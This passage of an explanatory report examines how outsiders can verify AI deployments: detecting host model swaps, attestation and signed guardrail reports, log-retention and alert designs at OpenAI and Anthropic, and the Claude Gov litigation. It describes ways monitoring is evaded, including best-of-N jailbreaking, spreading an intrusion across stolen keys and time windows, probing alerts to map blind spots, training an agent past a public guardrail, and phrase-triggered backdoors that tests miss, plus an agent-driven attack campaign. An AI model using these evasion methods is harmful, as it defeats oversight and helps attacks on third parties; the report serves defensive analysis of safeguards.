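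A host can make detection faster by sending some internal information with each answer. TOPLOC, an earlier method, records the 128 largest values in the model's last layer. Activation-DiFR, from Karvonen and colleagues, compresses the model's internal activity into a few numbers. It detects 4-bit quantization within two tokens, using 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC needs. The host has to run the true model to produce this internal information, or fingerprint, so it saves nothing by cheating. That deters a host trying to cut costs, but not an operator who prefers another model's answers, perhaps because that model refuses less. Such an operator could write the answer with the other model and then run the true model over the text to get a valid fingerprint. Token-DiFR would catch this because it checks how the model chose each token.

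These methods need the model's weights, so only the developer, or an auditor working with it, can use them on a closed model such as Claude. Token-DiFR also needs the host to use the requested random seeds and disclose how it picks tokens. Without that help, an auditor can set the temperature to zero, which removes the deliberate randomness, but a dishonest host could run the true model only for those requests.

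Karvonen and colleagues checked five public hosts of Llama 3.1 8B this way. Groq's answers were close to those of the full-precision model, and SiliconFlow's fitted the 8-bit version it advertised. Answers from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. For Cerebras and DeepInfra, much of the gap probably came from an older conversation format, so a difference alone does not prove that a host is cheating.

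Developers of open-weight models have their own reasons to check hosts, since customers may blame the model for a host's mistakes. In 2025 Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, published a "vendor verifier" that compares the tool calls made by hosts' copies of Kimi K2 with those made by a reference copy. Karvonen and colleagues report that some hosts reached only 61% to 72% similarity, but they consider the statistics coarse. Tool calls are still sensible to measure, because a customer building an agent would notice when they fail.

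A zero-knowledge proof, a stronger cryptographic method, would let a host prove that it ran the right computation without revealing the weights, but generating one is far too slow. One system that Karvonen and colleagues cite takes about half an hour per token for a model with 13 billion weights, so proving a 2,000-token answer would take more than a month.

### Safeguards that leave no mark on the answer

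Suppose the financial firm's host runs the right weights but has switched off a classifier that would have stopped one request in 1,000. The other 999 answers would be unchanged, and none of these identity tests would detect the missing classifier.

The auditor can send prompts that the classifier should block. If the system answers them, the classifier is probably off or out of date. If the system refuses, the auditor cannot tell whether the classifier blocked the prompt or the model refused because of its safety training. A classifier that only records scores, like the monitor in Claude Gov, has no effect on the answer.

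Some safeguards look the same to customers as a host secretly using another model for some requests. For example, Claude Fable 5's classifiers passed flagged requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, so customers got a mixture of answers from the two models. An identity test would have to allow for this published safeguard, and a host could then make a small secret swap without being detected.

### Attestation, from start-up to signed report

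Attestation gives outside parties a statement about the software itself, so they don't have to infer what is running from the system's answers. It relies on a secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, which the chip seals off even from the owner's administrators. The process has five steps.

1. The chip's maker builds a secret signing key into the chip and publishes a certificate that lets anyone recognise signatures made with it.
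2. When the enclave starts, the chip computes a hash of the software before running it. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. In a measured boot, each layer of software is hashed before it takes over, from the firmware up to the program that runs the model.
3. The outside party sends a random number, so that the operator cannot answer with an old report.
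4. The chip signs a report that contains the hashes and the random number.
5. The outside party checks the signature against the maker's certificate and compares the hashes with the ones it expected.

If the source code is public, the outside party can build the software and compute the expected hashes from it. *OpenPcc* (2026), a design for private AI services on ordinary commercial chips, compares six earlier designs, including Apple's Private Cloud Compute. Apple publishes the software images its servers run, so outsiders can inspect them, but it does not publish enough for anyone to rebuild them.

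The report also needs a hash of the weights, or it covers only the program that loads them. The developer can publish the hash of a secret model without revealing the model. Comparing hashes can show that two copies of a model are identical, but not how the model behaves. An auditor could test one copy thoroughly and then use attestation to confirm that a host runs the same model. *Attestable Audits*, by Schnabl and colleagues (2025), uses this approach to give users proof that the model they are talking to has passed an audit.

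An operator could also present a valid report from one machine and serve customers from another. OpenPcc prevents this by having each machine create an encryption key at start-up and including a hash of that key in the signed report. The customer encrypts the request so that only the attested machine can read it.

### Proving that a safeguard ran

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) applies attestation to safeguards. A guardrail is a program that checks an agent's inputs, outputs or tool calls and can block them. In this system, a company puts a public guardrail inside an enclave and loads its own private agent behind it. Every message passes through the guardrail. For each response, the chip signs a report that contains the hash of the guardrail program and a hash of the user's message together with the response. Without seeing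 the company's agent, the user can confirm that this guardrail handled this response.

They tested the system by altering the guardrail's code, the signed report and the response. The check caught all 210 attempts.

Attestation adds little overhead compared with cryptographic proofs. Cai and colleagues, Jin and colleagues, and OpenPcc's designers each measured how much a secure set-up slows a system.

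| Test | What ran in the enclave | Cost compared with an ordinary set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | Llama 3 8B on an Nvidia H100 chip | First token 9% to 16% later; 3% less output with 64 requests at once, 15% less with one |
| OpenPcc | Llama 3 8B on an H100 with a secure Intel processor | First token 7% later and 4% less output (medians) |
| Proof-of-Guardrail | A guardrail and agent on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves | 25% to 38% slower, plus 0.1 seconds for each signed report |

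Producing a report in OpenPcc takes about two seconds, but customers can reuse it for several minutes, so it adds only a few milliseconds per request. Speed is therefore a weak objection to attestation for a company serving many customers at once. Jin and colleagues needed a larger server, at 19 cents an hour instead of 1 cent, which is more than 18 times the price but still small in absolute terms.

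### What a valid report does not prove

A signed report shows that certain code ran, but not that the code works well. Jin and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, as one of their guardrails, and it caught only 54% of the unsafe content in their test set. A company could therefore prove that the guardrail checked every response even if nearly half of the unsafe ones got through. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising their system as proof of safety.

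The guardrail also has to be public so that users can compute its hash, which lets a dishonest company study it and train its agent to get past it. If the agent can run commands inside the enclave, it may be able to bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest letting companies load only prompts and other text that cannot run as code.

In the experiment, the agent's model, GPT-5.1, and Llama Guard both ran outside the enclave, and the attested program called them over the internet. The attestation report proves that the program sent the response to a service offering Llama Guard, but the user still has to trust that service not to substitute another model. Attestation can rule out a substitution only if the classifier's weights are inside the enclave as well.

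A report also covers only the machines and responses it accompanies. A customer who insists on a report for every session can be sure about those sessions. But a regulator cannot tell from valid reports whether a company ever runs the model without its classifier, because the company could run an unattested copy elsewhere.

### When the operator owns the chip

Every attestation depends on someone to vouch for the chip. For Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, that is Amazon. This works for a customer checking a small company that rents Amazon's servers, but it is much less useful to a developer who wants to know what Amazon itself is running, because Amazon would be vouching for its own machines. OpenPcc's designers make the same objection to Apple, which runs its service and also makes the chips used to attest to it. They use Intel and Nvidia chips instead, so that the company signing the attestation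 is not the one running the model.

On-premises deployment is a harder problem because the customer, who might want to switch off a safeguard, has the machine in its own building and can open it. OpenPcc's security analysis assumes that attackers control all the software outside the enclave, but it excludes side channels (ways to learn secrets from a chip's physical behaviour or memory traffic) and relies on chip makers to deal with them.

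In 2025 attacks such as WireTap and TEE.fail, academic researchers placed inexpensive equipment between a server's processor and its memory, watched the encrypted traffic and recovered signing keys from secure chips. Anyone with such a key can sign a false report of what a machine is running, and the report will pass all of the outside party's checks. Intel and AMD, which make the processors, replied that their products are not designed to withstand physical attacks of this kind.

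That answer is easier to accept for a large cloud, where an attacker would have to get into a guarded building and the cloud company has a reputation to lose. It gives little reassurance to a developer whose model runs on a customer's own server, where the customer is the party under scrutiny. Attestation there still catches accidents, outdated software and operators who lack the skill or will to attack the hardware. Against a determined operator, the developer also needs another way to check that nobody has opened the machine, such as seals, cameras or an inspector.

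### Checking a report without a connection

Checking a signature does not require contact with the machine that produced it. In Jin and colleagues' system, a user needs the guardrail's public code, the message, the response, the signed report and the platform's public key to run the check. It takes about five milliseconds on a computer with no network connection. Someone could therefore carry a report out of an isolated site on a disk, and anyone with the right public key could verify it.

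Producing the report can be harder on an isolated network. An OpenPcc server sends its evidence to Intel's online verification service, which returns the signed result. An isolated server cannot reach that service, so the auditor would need the chip's raw report, the maker's certificates and the software to check them.

Working offline also weakens two of the checks, the first of which is whether the chip is still trustworthy. Chip makers publish lists of compromised keys and outdated firmware, and an auditor using last month's list may accept a key that the maker has since withdrawn. Even online, the result depends on how strict the auditor is. For example, OpenPcc's prototype accepts chips that Intel's service labels "OutOfDate".

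The other problem is timing. An auditor can have a courier carry a random number into the site and bring back a report that contains it, which proves that the machine produced the report after the number arrived. But if the courier comes once a month, the operator could load the approved software for the visit and replace it afterwards. More frequent or unannounced visits would make this harder.

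The replay method can also work offline. An operator could record a sample of answers with their prompts and seeds, and the developer could replay them elsewhere against its own copy of the weights. This would show whether those answers came from the true model, but not who picked the sample or what they left out. On a classified network, the prompts may also be too secret to release.

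## What usage records show when the model runs in a connected cloud

Even if a host proves that it runs the right model behind the right classifiers, a customer could still be using that model to break into another company. To find out what people use a model for, someone has to look at their prompts and the model's answers. On connected servers the operator can store both, but for much of 2026 developers and their business customers disagreed about who should keep the records and who may read them.

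### Misuse that no single request reveals

A classifier that scores each request and keeps no record cannot tell how many similar requests an account has sent. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of one prompt in the hope that one gets through. If each version has a 1% chance of success, 300 versions give about a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95). One blocked request may be a misunderstanding, but nearly 300 from one account in an hour are probably an attack. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* cites best-of-N jailbreaking, along with espionage and extortion campaigns, as a reason for storing prompts.

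A patient attacker may never trigger a block. For example, a criminal might steal two API keys (the passwords that let software use a model) from the financial firm with the investment assistant and use them to prepare an attack on a payments company.

| Day | Key | Request | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Summarise the published flaws in a brand of file-transfer server | A technician is planning updates |
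| 3 | B | Write a program that finds out which version of that server runs at each of these addresses | The firm is listing its equipment |
| 6 | A | Explain how remote-access tools reconnect after a restart | Staff work from home |
| 8 | B | List what a common security product records | An audit is coming |
| 11 | A | Fix a script that copies new files to cloud storage | Backups |
| 12 | B | Draft a firm letter demanding payment within three days | A client owes money |

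A classifier that blocked all six requests would be useless to the firm's own technicians, but together the requests look like preparations for theft and extortion. The example extends one that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave to reporters. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, she describes someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, about remote access or what security tools can detect.

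Other details could connect the requests. Both keys might be used from the same unfamiliar network address at three in the morning, and the server addresses sent on day 3 belong to a company the firm has no dealings with. A record of times, accounts and network addresses would reveal the shared address. Noticing that the same brand of server came up on days 1 and 3 requires the text, or at least notes made from it. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), says no system can detect behaviour over time without remembering something.

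*Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation from Anthropic's September threat report in which an AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. The operation targeted about 50 organisations.

How long the records last also matters. The six requests above fit into 30 days, but an attacker who made one every two weeks would never have more than three in any 30-day window. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic explained why it has to compare requests over time, but not why the period should be 30 days.

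### Why providers want records and customers object

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, it began requiring every platform that offered the models to store prompts and answers for 30 days. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warned corporate readers that the rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements. According to Axios, Anthropic predicted in a risk report that customers would dislike the rule and that it could hurt the business, especially if competitors did not adopt a similar one.

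Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published on 1 September, gives the reasons for keeping records. Criminals had stolen or misused business customers' credentials, and some attacks involved agents that acted destructively on their own. A thief with a valid key looks like the customer, so the provider has to know what the customer normally does to notice a change. These are good reasons for keeping some records. But Anthropic did not say how many attacks stored records had exposed that single-request checks had missed, so outsiders cannot judge how much keeping records for 30 days helps.

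Many customers accepted the argument but still could not use the models. Law firms hold privileged material (confidential exchanges with clients that a court cannot normally demand), and letting an outsider read it may weaken that protection. Banks must keep their clients' information secret and hold non-public information about companies. Drug makers handle safety reports that only certain people may see. Anthropic's reviewers would not have qualified to read this material, though these firms already employ reviewers with the right training and clearance.

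Storing data with Anthropic was a problem even if nobody there looked at it, because a firm that gives a new vendor custody of sensitive data may have to notify all its clients, change contracts and satisfy its own audit rules. Eight members of a group that represents the security chiefs of the largest US banks worked with Anthropic on who would hold the data and the keys, what data automated review could access, and when a person could look at it. Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers in total. Help Net Security reasonably calls them a self-selected group of large buyers, but they had a specific objection. They accepted monitoring and wanted to choose the reviewer.

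### Who stores the content and who reviews it

Together, OpenAI and Anthropic now offer at least eight arrangements. The table assumes that whoever stores the content also holds the encryption keys, unless the company says otherwise.

| Arrangement | Who stores prompts and answers | Who holds the keys | Who sees an alert | Who can review the content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI default | OpenAI, up to 30 days | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
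| OpenAI modified abuse monitoring | Nobody, for abuse monitoring; some features store data | OpenAI, for those features | OpenAI, from single requests | The customer, from its own records |
| OpenAI zero data retention | Nobody, with exceptions | OpenAI, for the exceptions | OpenAI, from single requests | The customer, from its own records |
| Zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | The customer, 30 days | The customer can add a key of its own | The customer in full; OpenAI gets category and severity | The customer |
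| Private Retention with Private Safety Processing | OpenAI | The customer, according to the August preview | The customer in full; OpenAI gets category and severity | The customer; OpenAI only if the law requires it |
| OpenAI Safety Retention | OpenAI, for flagged content | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Anthropic 30-day retention | Anthropic or the cloud company | The same company; customer keys optional | Anthropic, or whoever runs the monitoring | A small group of approved reviewers |
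| Anthropic Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer | The customer | The customer | The customer |

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which can hold prompts, answers and their classifier scores. It may keep these logs longer than 30 days if the law requires it or if reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people. Outside contractors help review some flagged content and, according to OpenAI's *Sub-processor list*, may keep samples only for as long as the review lasts.

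A customer needs OpenAI's approval for modified abuse monitoring, which keeps prompts and answers out of the abuse monitoring logs. The customer then becomes responsible for ensuring that its users follow OpenAI's policies. The exclusion covers customer content, so OpenAI can apparently still keep classifier scores. Zero data retention excludes the same content and also stops answers from being stored for later retrieval.

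Even with that setting on, OpenAI may keep some data. The setting doesn't cover its service for running agents, which stores data until the customer deletes it. A cache on the chips can hold an encrypted form of the model's working memory for up to 24 hours. If a classifier detects possible child sexual abuse material in an image, OpenAI keeps the image for a person to review, because US law requires it to report such material.

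The safety checks that work with zero data retention examine one interaction at a time, so they would probably miss the intrusion in the table of requests. In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a way to address this, called Private Safety Processing. *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by the consultancy Convective, adds details from OpenAI's implementation guide. For a customer with zero data retention, Private Safety Processing works as follows.

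1. The model answers the request, and a classifier scores the exchange.
2. If the classifier refers the exchange for further checks, or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and answer and writes them to the customer's own storage at Amazon or Microsoft.
3. OpenAI keeps an index entry and a pointer to the record, but no copy. The customer must not delete the record for 30 days.
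4. Automated systems read related records together and look for a pattern.
5. If they find one, the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI's staff see only its category and severity, and can use them to decide whether to act against the account.
6. The customer investigates. To appeal, or to help with an investigation, it can choose to show OpenAI the content.

The sampling in step 2 limits what the system can find. If the classifier referred none of the six requests and the rule selected one exchange in ten, the system would have only an 11% chance of storing at least two of them. Real intrusions often take far more requests, and one with 300 requests would leave about 30 records. Detection therefore depends heavily on how readily the classifier refers exchanges that look slightly odd but do not justify a block.

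OpenAI can also require a particular customer to accept storage on OpenAI's servers as a condition of using certain models. Under Private Retention, the content is encrypted and people at OpenAI do not review it unless the law requires them to. The August preview promised that customers would control the keys to anything OpenAI stored and that OpenAI's staff would have no copy of those keys. To carry out a review required by law, staff would seem to need either the customer's help or some other way to decrypt the content. OpenAI refers customers to an appendix of its technical white paper for details.

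OpenAI can impose Safety Retention, which is stricter, on a customer when reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read whatever the classifiers flag. In both cases OpenAI notifies the customer in writing beforehand.

Anthropic's 30-day rule covers what it calls Covered Models, so far only the Fable and Mythos models. By default, none of its staff can read the stored conversations. When an automated system flags a conversation, one of a few approved reviewers can open it, and Anthropic records each access in a log it describes as tamper-proof. Eligible customers can add their own keys and receive records of who opened their conversations.

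Enterprise Frontier Safeguards moves storage and review to the customer. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, including work on cyber or biological weapons and the use of stolen credentials. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic did not disclose the length of the window. When the systems find a pattern, they create a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or answers. The customer's security team can load the case into the software it already uses for other alerts and look up the conversations in the customer's own storage.

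Customer-owned storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review are separate options, so a customer can move its records to its own storage and still let Anthropic's reviewers read flagged ones. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but the customer pays its cloud company for storage and data transfers and needs staff to handle the alerts.

Both systems were in use by December 2026, though neither was available everywhere. OpenAI began introducing Private Safety Processing to API customers in phases on 22 September, according to Convective. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that Anthropic opened its system to customers in late November, and Pogorelec describes it as a public beta. Under Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal business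 applications during the transition. Classifiers still check each request in real time, and Anthropic can withdraw the exception, including in response to misuse.

In August, Gogia said that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. Three months later, a customer who had turned on all of Anthropic's new options held both the case and the alert.

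### When Amazon, Google or Microsoft hosts the model

The 30-day rule applies to Fable and Mythos models on every cloud, but which company holds the records depends on the service. Amazon holds them on Bedrock, and Google holds them on its equivalent service. Amazon also sells the Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic handles the stored data, so two customers who use Claude through Amazon can have their prompts held by different companies. In Microsoft's Foundry service, customers set retention for a whole Azure subscription, so a firm with zero data retention needs a separate subscription to use these models.

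The company that runs the detection can also change. Pogorelec reports that with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on Bedrock or Google's managed service, the cloud company operates the safeguards and all the data stays in its environment. Anthropic then depends on Amazon or Google to keep the monitoring switched on and up to date. Anthropic had announced the same controls for Microsoft's customers, but support for Foundry was still to come in late November.

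Microsoft also hosts OpenAI's models in its Azure cloud. It encrypts data stored there with a Microsoft key by default, and customers who want to control access have to supply their own.

An attack split across accounts is harder to detect when different companies hold the records. Suppose the criminal's key A belongs to a Bedrock customer and key B to a firm that buys directly from Anthropic. Half of the six requests would be in one company's storage and half in another's, and neither half would look suspicious on its own. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe detection across accounts, but neither says in its announcements whether this covers accounts that belong to different customers or are on different clouds. Sharing alerts between companies could help, but not with requests that look too ordinary to trigger an alert.

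### A customer who reviews alerts about itself

Alerting the customer works well when someone has stolen the customer's key. As the victim, the customer has good reason to investigate, and it can find out whether its contractor was working at three in the morning. Alerting the customer also works when an agent breaks into an internal database without being told to, since the customer will usually want to stop it.

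Suppose the customer is a security company that secretly breaks into other firms for paying clients, and the manager who runs the intrusions also reviews the alerts. Under OpenAI's default logs or Anthropic's 30-day retention, the provider's reviewers can read the flagged exchanges and judge them for themselves. Under Private Safety Processing, OpenAI learns that the account triggered an alert, such as one for severe cyber activity. It can close the account on that basis, but honest security testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission, would trigger the same alert.

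Suppose 100 customers trigger it in a month and 95 of them are honest testers. If OpenAI closes every account, it punishes those 95 along with the five guilty customers. If it asks for an explanation first, the guilty customers decide which records to show. A reviewer who could read everything would still make mistakes, because a prompt rarely proves that a target gave permission, but would have much more evidence than a category and a severity.

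The guilty manager can also use the full alerts to find out what the system misses, by changing one habit at a time, such as the spacing of requests or the number of accounts. Any alarm that notifies the attacker has this problem, which a provider avoids by reviewing usage privately.

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards appears more vulnerable here. According to Anthropic's announcement, the system sends the flags to the customer. The announcement does not mention a summary for Anthropic like the one OpenAI receives. If Anthropic gets no summary, the manager can close the case and nobody outside the customer's company will know it existed. The real-time classifiers would still block the most blatant requests.

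A customer who controls the storage might also delete the records. Under OpenAI's design, the index would still list them, so an automated check could reveal that some were missing. Missing records would be grounds for suspicion, but the check could not recover their contents.

Both providers can take back some control. OpenAI can move a customer to Safety Retention, but the written notice gives the manager time to stop or to use another company's model. Anthropic can withdraw the temporary zero-retention exception. Either provider first needs a reason to suspect the customer, and if the alerts are too vague, that reason may have to come from a victim or the police.

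The main protection is probably the provider's choice of customers. OpenAI and Anthropic offer these arrangements only to organisations they consider eligible, so a criminal who signs up with a false name and a credit card will normally remain under the provider's own monitoring. Eligibility checks protect much less against an established company or government agency whose leaders have approved a use the provider forbids. If a ministry used a model for mass surveillance on its minister's orders, the ministry's own reviewers might see nothing to report. Anthropic also does not include surveillance in its examples of what its system looks for.

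### What an independent auditor can see

An independent auditor needs permission under all of these arrangements, unless a law or court order grants access. Where the provider stores the content, the auditor has to ask the provider, which may be bound by its promises to customers. Under Private Safety Processing with customer storage, or Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with all its options on, the customer decides who reads the prompts and alerts. The company that runs the detection decides who may examine the software and its thresholds. With plain zero data retention, the customer's application logs may be the only record of the prompts.

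Even with permission, an auditor cannot see deleted records. An auditor who visits once a year and finds 30 days of logs sees about 8% of the year. If the system stores only flagged and sampled exchanges, the auditor sees only a fraction of that, and which exchanges are included depends partly on the classifier being audited. Misuse that the classifier missed is the least likely to be in the logs. Gogia told CBINEWS that Private Safety Processing is a way to detect misuse, not a forensic record, and that OpenAI had never presented it as one. A customer that may have to reconstruct an incident needs to keep fuller logs of its own.

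Auditors can check some of the privacy promises without reading anyone's prompts. Access logs, if complete, can show who opened which conversations. Attestation could add evidence that only an approved program read the stored records. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali recommends combining attestation with encryption for stronger guarantees than a written policy can give. Tetali leads OpenAI's work on such infrastructure and lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved difficulties. In an appeal, for instance, someone has to judge a disputed alert, which is harder when the system keeps people from seeing the content.

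An auditor could test the detection by staging an attack. With the consent of the provider and a customer, the auditor would make the six requests from two of the customer's accounts, with a dummy company as the target, and wait for an alert. If 20 varied attacks all triggered alerts, the auditor could use the 3/*n* rule to estimate that the miss rate for attacks of that kind is below about 15%. The auditor could repeat the test through Bedrock and through Anthropic's own platform to see whether both catch the same attacks. If the customer's security team were not told in advance, the auditor would also learn how the team responds to an alert.

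## What can be checked on air-gapped networks and customer-owned hardware

Staging an attack requires a connection to the model and a provider willing to take part. When a model runs on a classified network or on a server in the customer's own building, an outsider cannot send the six requests and wait for an alert. Outsiders rely instead on the operator's records, reports from people allowed inside, and the contract. The most detailed public account of such a deployment comes from the lawsuit Anthropic brought after the US government blacklisted the company.

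### What the court record shows about Claude Gov

The US military began using Claude Gov, a set of Claude models for national security users, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners in March 2025. In its order of 27 August 2026, the US District Court for the Northern District of California described three layers of protection in commercial Claude and how the military version differs.

| Protection | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov | What Anthropic can check on a military network |
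|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Part of the weights | Part of the weights | Nothing directly, though it can study its own copy |
| Monitoring | Detects harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervenes | Records a risk score for each prompt and cannot intervene | Nothing, because it cannot read the scores |
| Usage policy | A contract | A contract with fewer restrictions | Nothing, because it cannot see the prompts |

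By January 2026 the military's usage policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The monitor's scores could help someone enforce those two prohibitions, but the court did not say who, if anyone, reads them.

The court called these facts undisputed, but they come mainly from sworn declarations by two Anthropic executives, and nobody inspected the military's servers for the court. The government had a strong reason to contest the declarations, since its case began with the claim that Anthropic had a back door. It was also auditing its existing Anthropic software for intrusions and did not tell the court it had found any. Uncontradicted statements from an interested party are normally weak evidence, but these are stronger because an opponent with access to the machines conceded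 the point.

It is undisputed that using a deployed model does not change its weights. Its behaviour therefore cannot drift by itself, and Anthropic can change it only by training a new model to replace the old one. The operator can confirm without Anthropic's help that the weights are unchanged by comparing a hash computed on the day of the tests with one computed months later. This check does not cover the system prompt, the tools or the monitor, which somebody could still change.

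The military tests new models with prompts that imitate real tasks. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests and only responds to feedback. The military therefore knows much more than Anthropic about how Claude behaves on military networks.

Anything Anthropic learns about the model's use probably comes from people. In early 2026 one of its executives questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts media reports that the contractor was Palantir and the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic could not have seen the prompts, so the executive had presumably heard about the operation from a partner or the press. Amodei later told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to this use. The government still cited the question as a reason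 to distrust the company, and that may discourage other suppliers from asking how their models are used.

### The government's objection to vendor control

Although Anthropic could see too little of how Claude was being used, the government argued that the company had too much control over it. The government's case rested on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if the company thought the military had crossed its red lines.

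The government's argument changed during the lawsuit. On 17 March 2026 Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk from model updates. By the summer, government lawyers were telling the court that real-time access was not the department's "true concern". They worried instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version of Claude before delivering it, so that the model followed the company's moral judgements.

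The district court rejected this argument too, for three reasons. The military tests each new version, and the government offered no evidence that those tests would miss a planted flaw. The military also decides when to install a new version. Finally, many software suppliers could hide something in an update, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

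The first reason is the weakest technically. The court was deciding whether the government had supported its claim, and it had not. But tests can easily miss a backdoor that responds only to a particular phrase. The military's contractors may be able to examine the weights, but no method can reliably show that a large model has no backdoor. The government had therefore identified a real gap in what an operator can verify. The same gap exists for models from OpenAI and Google, which the Pentagon was installing at the time.

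The parallel case concerned a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions under the narrower law at issue there. In response to Anthropic's point about the missing kill switch, the majority said that the company shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version, and that the military cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber". The majority read the 2018 law as covering any supplier who can manipulate a product so that it fails to work, whatever the motive.

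The majority also observed that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, had suggested at the hearing that the government's case could hold even without a kill switch. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes him telling the parties to set the kill switch aside because "the model is unpredictable". The America First Policy Institute, the only outside group to file a brief for the government, argues similarly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier's ability to withhold or alter critical technology can be a risk even if the supplier intends no sabotage.

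In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson read "manipulate" as requiring deception, which would exclude a contractor that openly enforces its terms. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed three major rulings for the executive since 2018. The government had also appealed an earlier injunction in the California case, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

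Neither court found that Anthropic could access a running model. The courts applied different statutes and disagreed about whether control over the next version is enough to make a supplier a risk.

The dispute shows that if a developer controls software that can block forbidden requests in a military deployment, that software can also interrupt an operation. Software that only records requests avoids this problem, and Claude Gov's monitor already works this way. If the military gave Anthropic's cleared staff a monthly count of high scores, Anthropic would learn something about compliance without gaining a veto. The count would help only if the scores measured the right thing and Anthropic could trust the military to report them accurately.

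### What OpenAI and Google agreed to

As written, OpenAI's terms give it much more control than Anthropic had. Besides limiting the deployment to the cloud, OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, refuses to supply models with their guardrails off, and can end the contract if the government breaks it. Its cleared staff include engineers placed with the government as well as safety researchers.

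If OpenAI's classifiers can block a request, OpenAI has more power to interrupt an operation than Anthropic ever did. The Pentagon accepted this arrangement anyway, so it evidently did not object to all vendor control. Reason's *Anthropic's “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints the D.C. Circuit majority's explanation that Anthropic had refused a contract term the department considered essential. That term allowed "all lawful uses", while OpenAI's contract permits "all lawful purposes" with added restrictions.

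The published restrictions are narrower than OpenAI's red lines, and each depends on facts outside the model.

| OpenAI's red line | What the published contract language rules out | What a checker would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | Intentional domestic surveillance of US persons, including with purchased data | Whose data it is, where it came from and what the user intended |
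| No directing of autonomous weapons | Independently directing them where law, regulation or department policy requires human control | Whether a person makes the decision, and what the policy requires |
| No high-stakes automated decisions | Making decisions that need a human decision-maker's approval under the same rules | Whether a person with authority gave approval |

The second row matters most if policy changes. OpenAI says its contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, so later changes cannot loosen the limits. The published extract gives a date for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, 25 January 2023, but none for the general phrase "law, regulation, or Department policy". Without the full contract, a reader cannot tell whether another clause ties that phrase to the rules in force at signing.

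OpenAI says the department affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, will not use the service without a new agreement. This commitment would be easier to check, because someone with the list of accounts could see which agencies hold them without reading any prompts. However, an agency could still get answers through another unit's account.

Google's arrangement appears to be nearly the opposite of OpenAI's. According to press reports, its agreement for classified work requires it to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. That could mean removing a filter that wrongly blocks reports about explosives, or removing most of the filters. Outside parties cannot tell which by testing the public version of Gemini, Google's model, because the filters on the classified version may differ.

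### What a classifier cannot see

In the internal memo that described OpenAI's safety layer as "safety theater", Amodei reportedly argued that a classifier cannot determine whether a person reviews the model's output before anyone acts on it, or where the data in a prompt came from.

Suppose an analyst pastes 500 location records into a prompt and asks which phones are regularly at the same address overnight. The records might come from a foreign network or from a data broker that sells Americans' locations. If the analyst has removed the country codes and place names, the prompt can be identical in both cases. A classifier gives identical prompts the same score, so it must block both or allow both.

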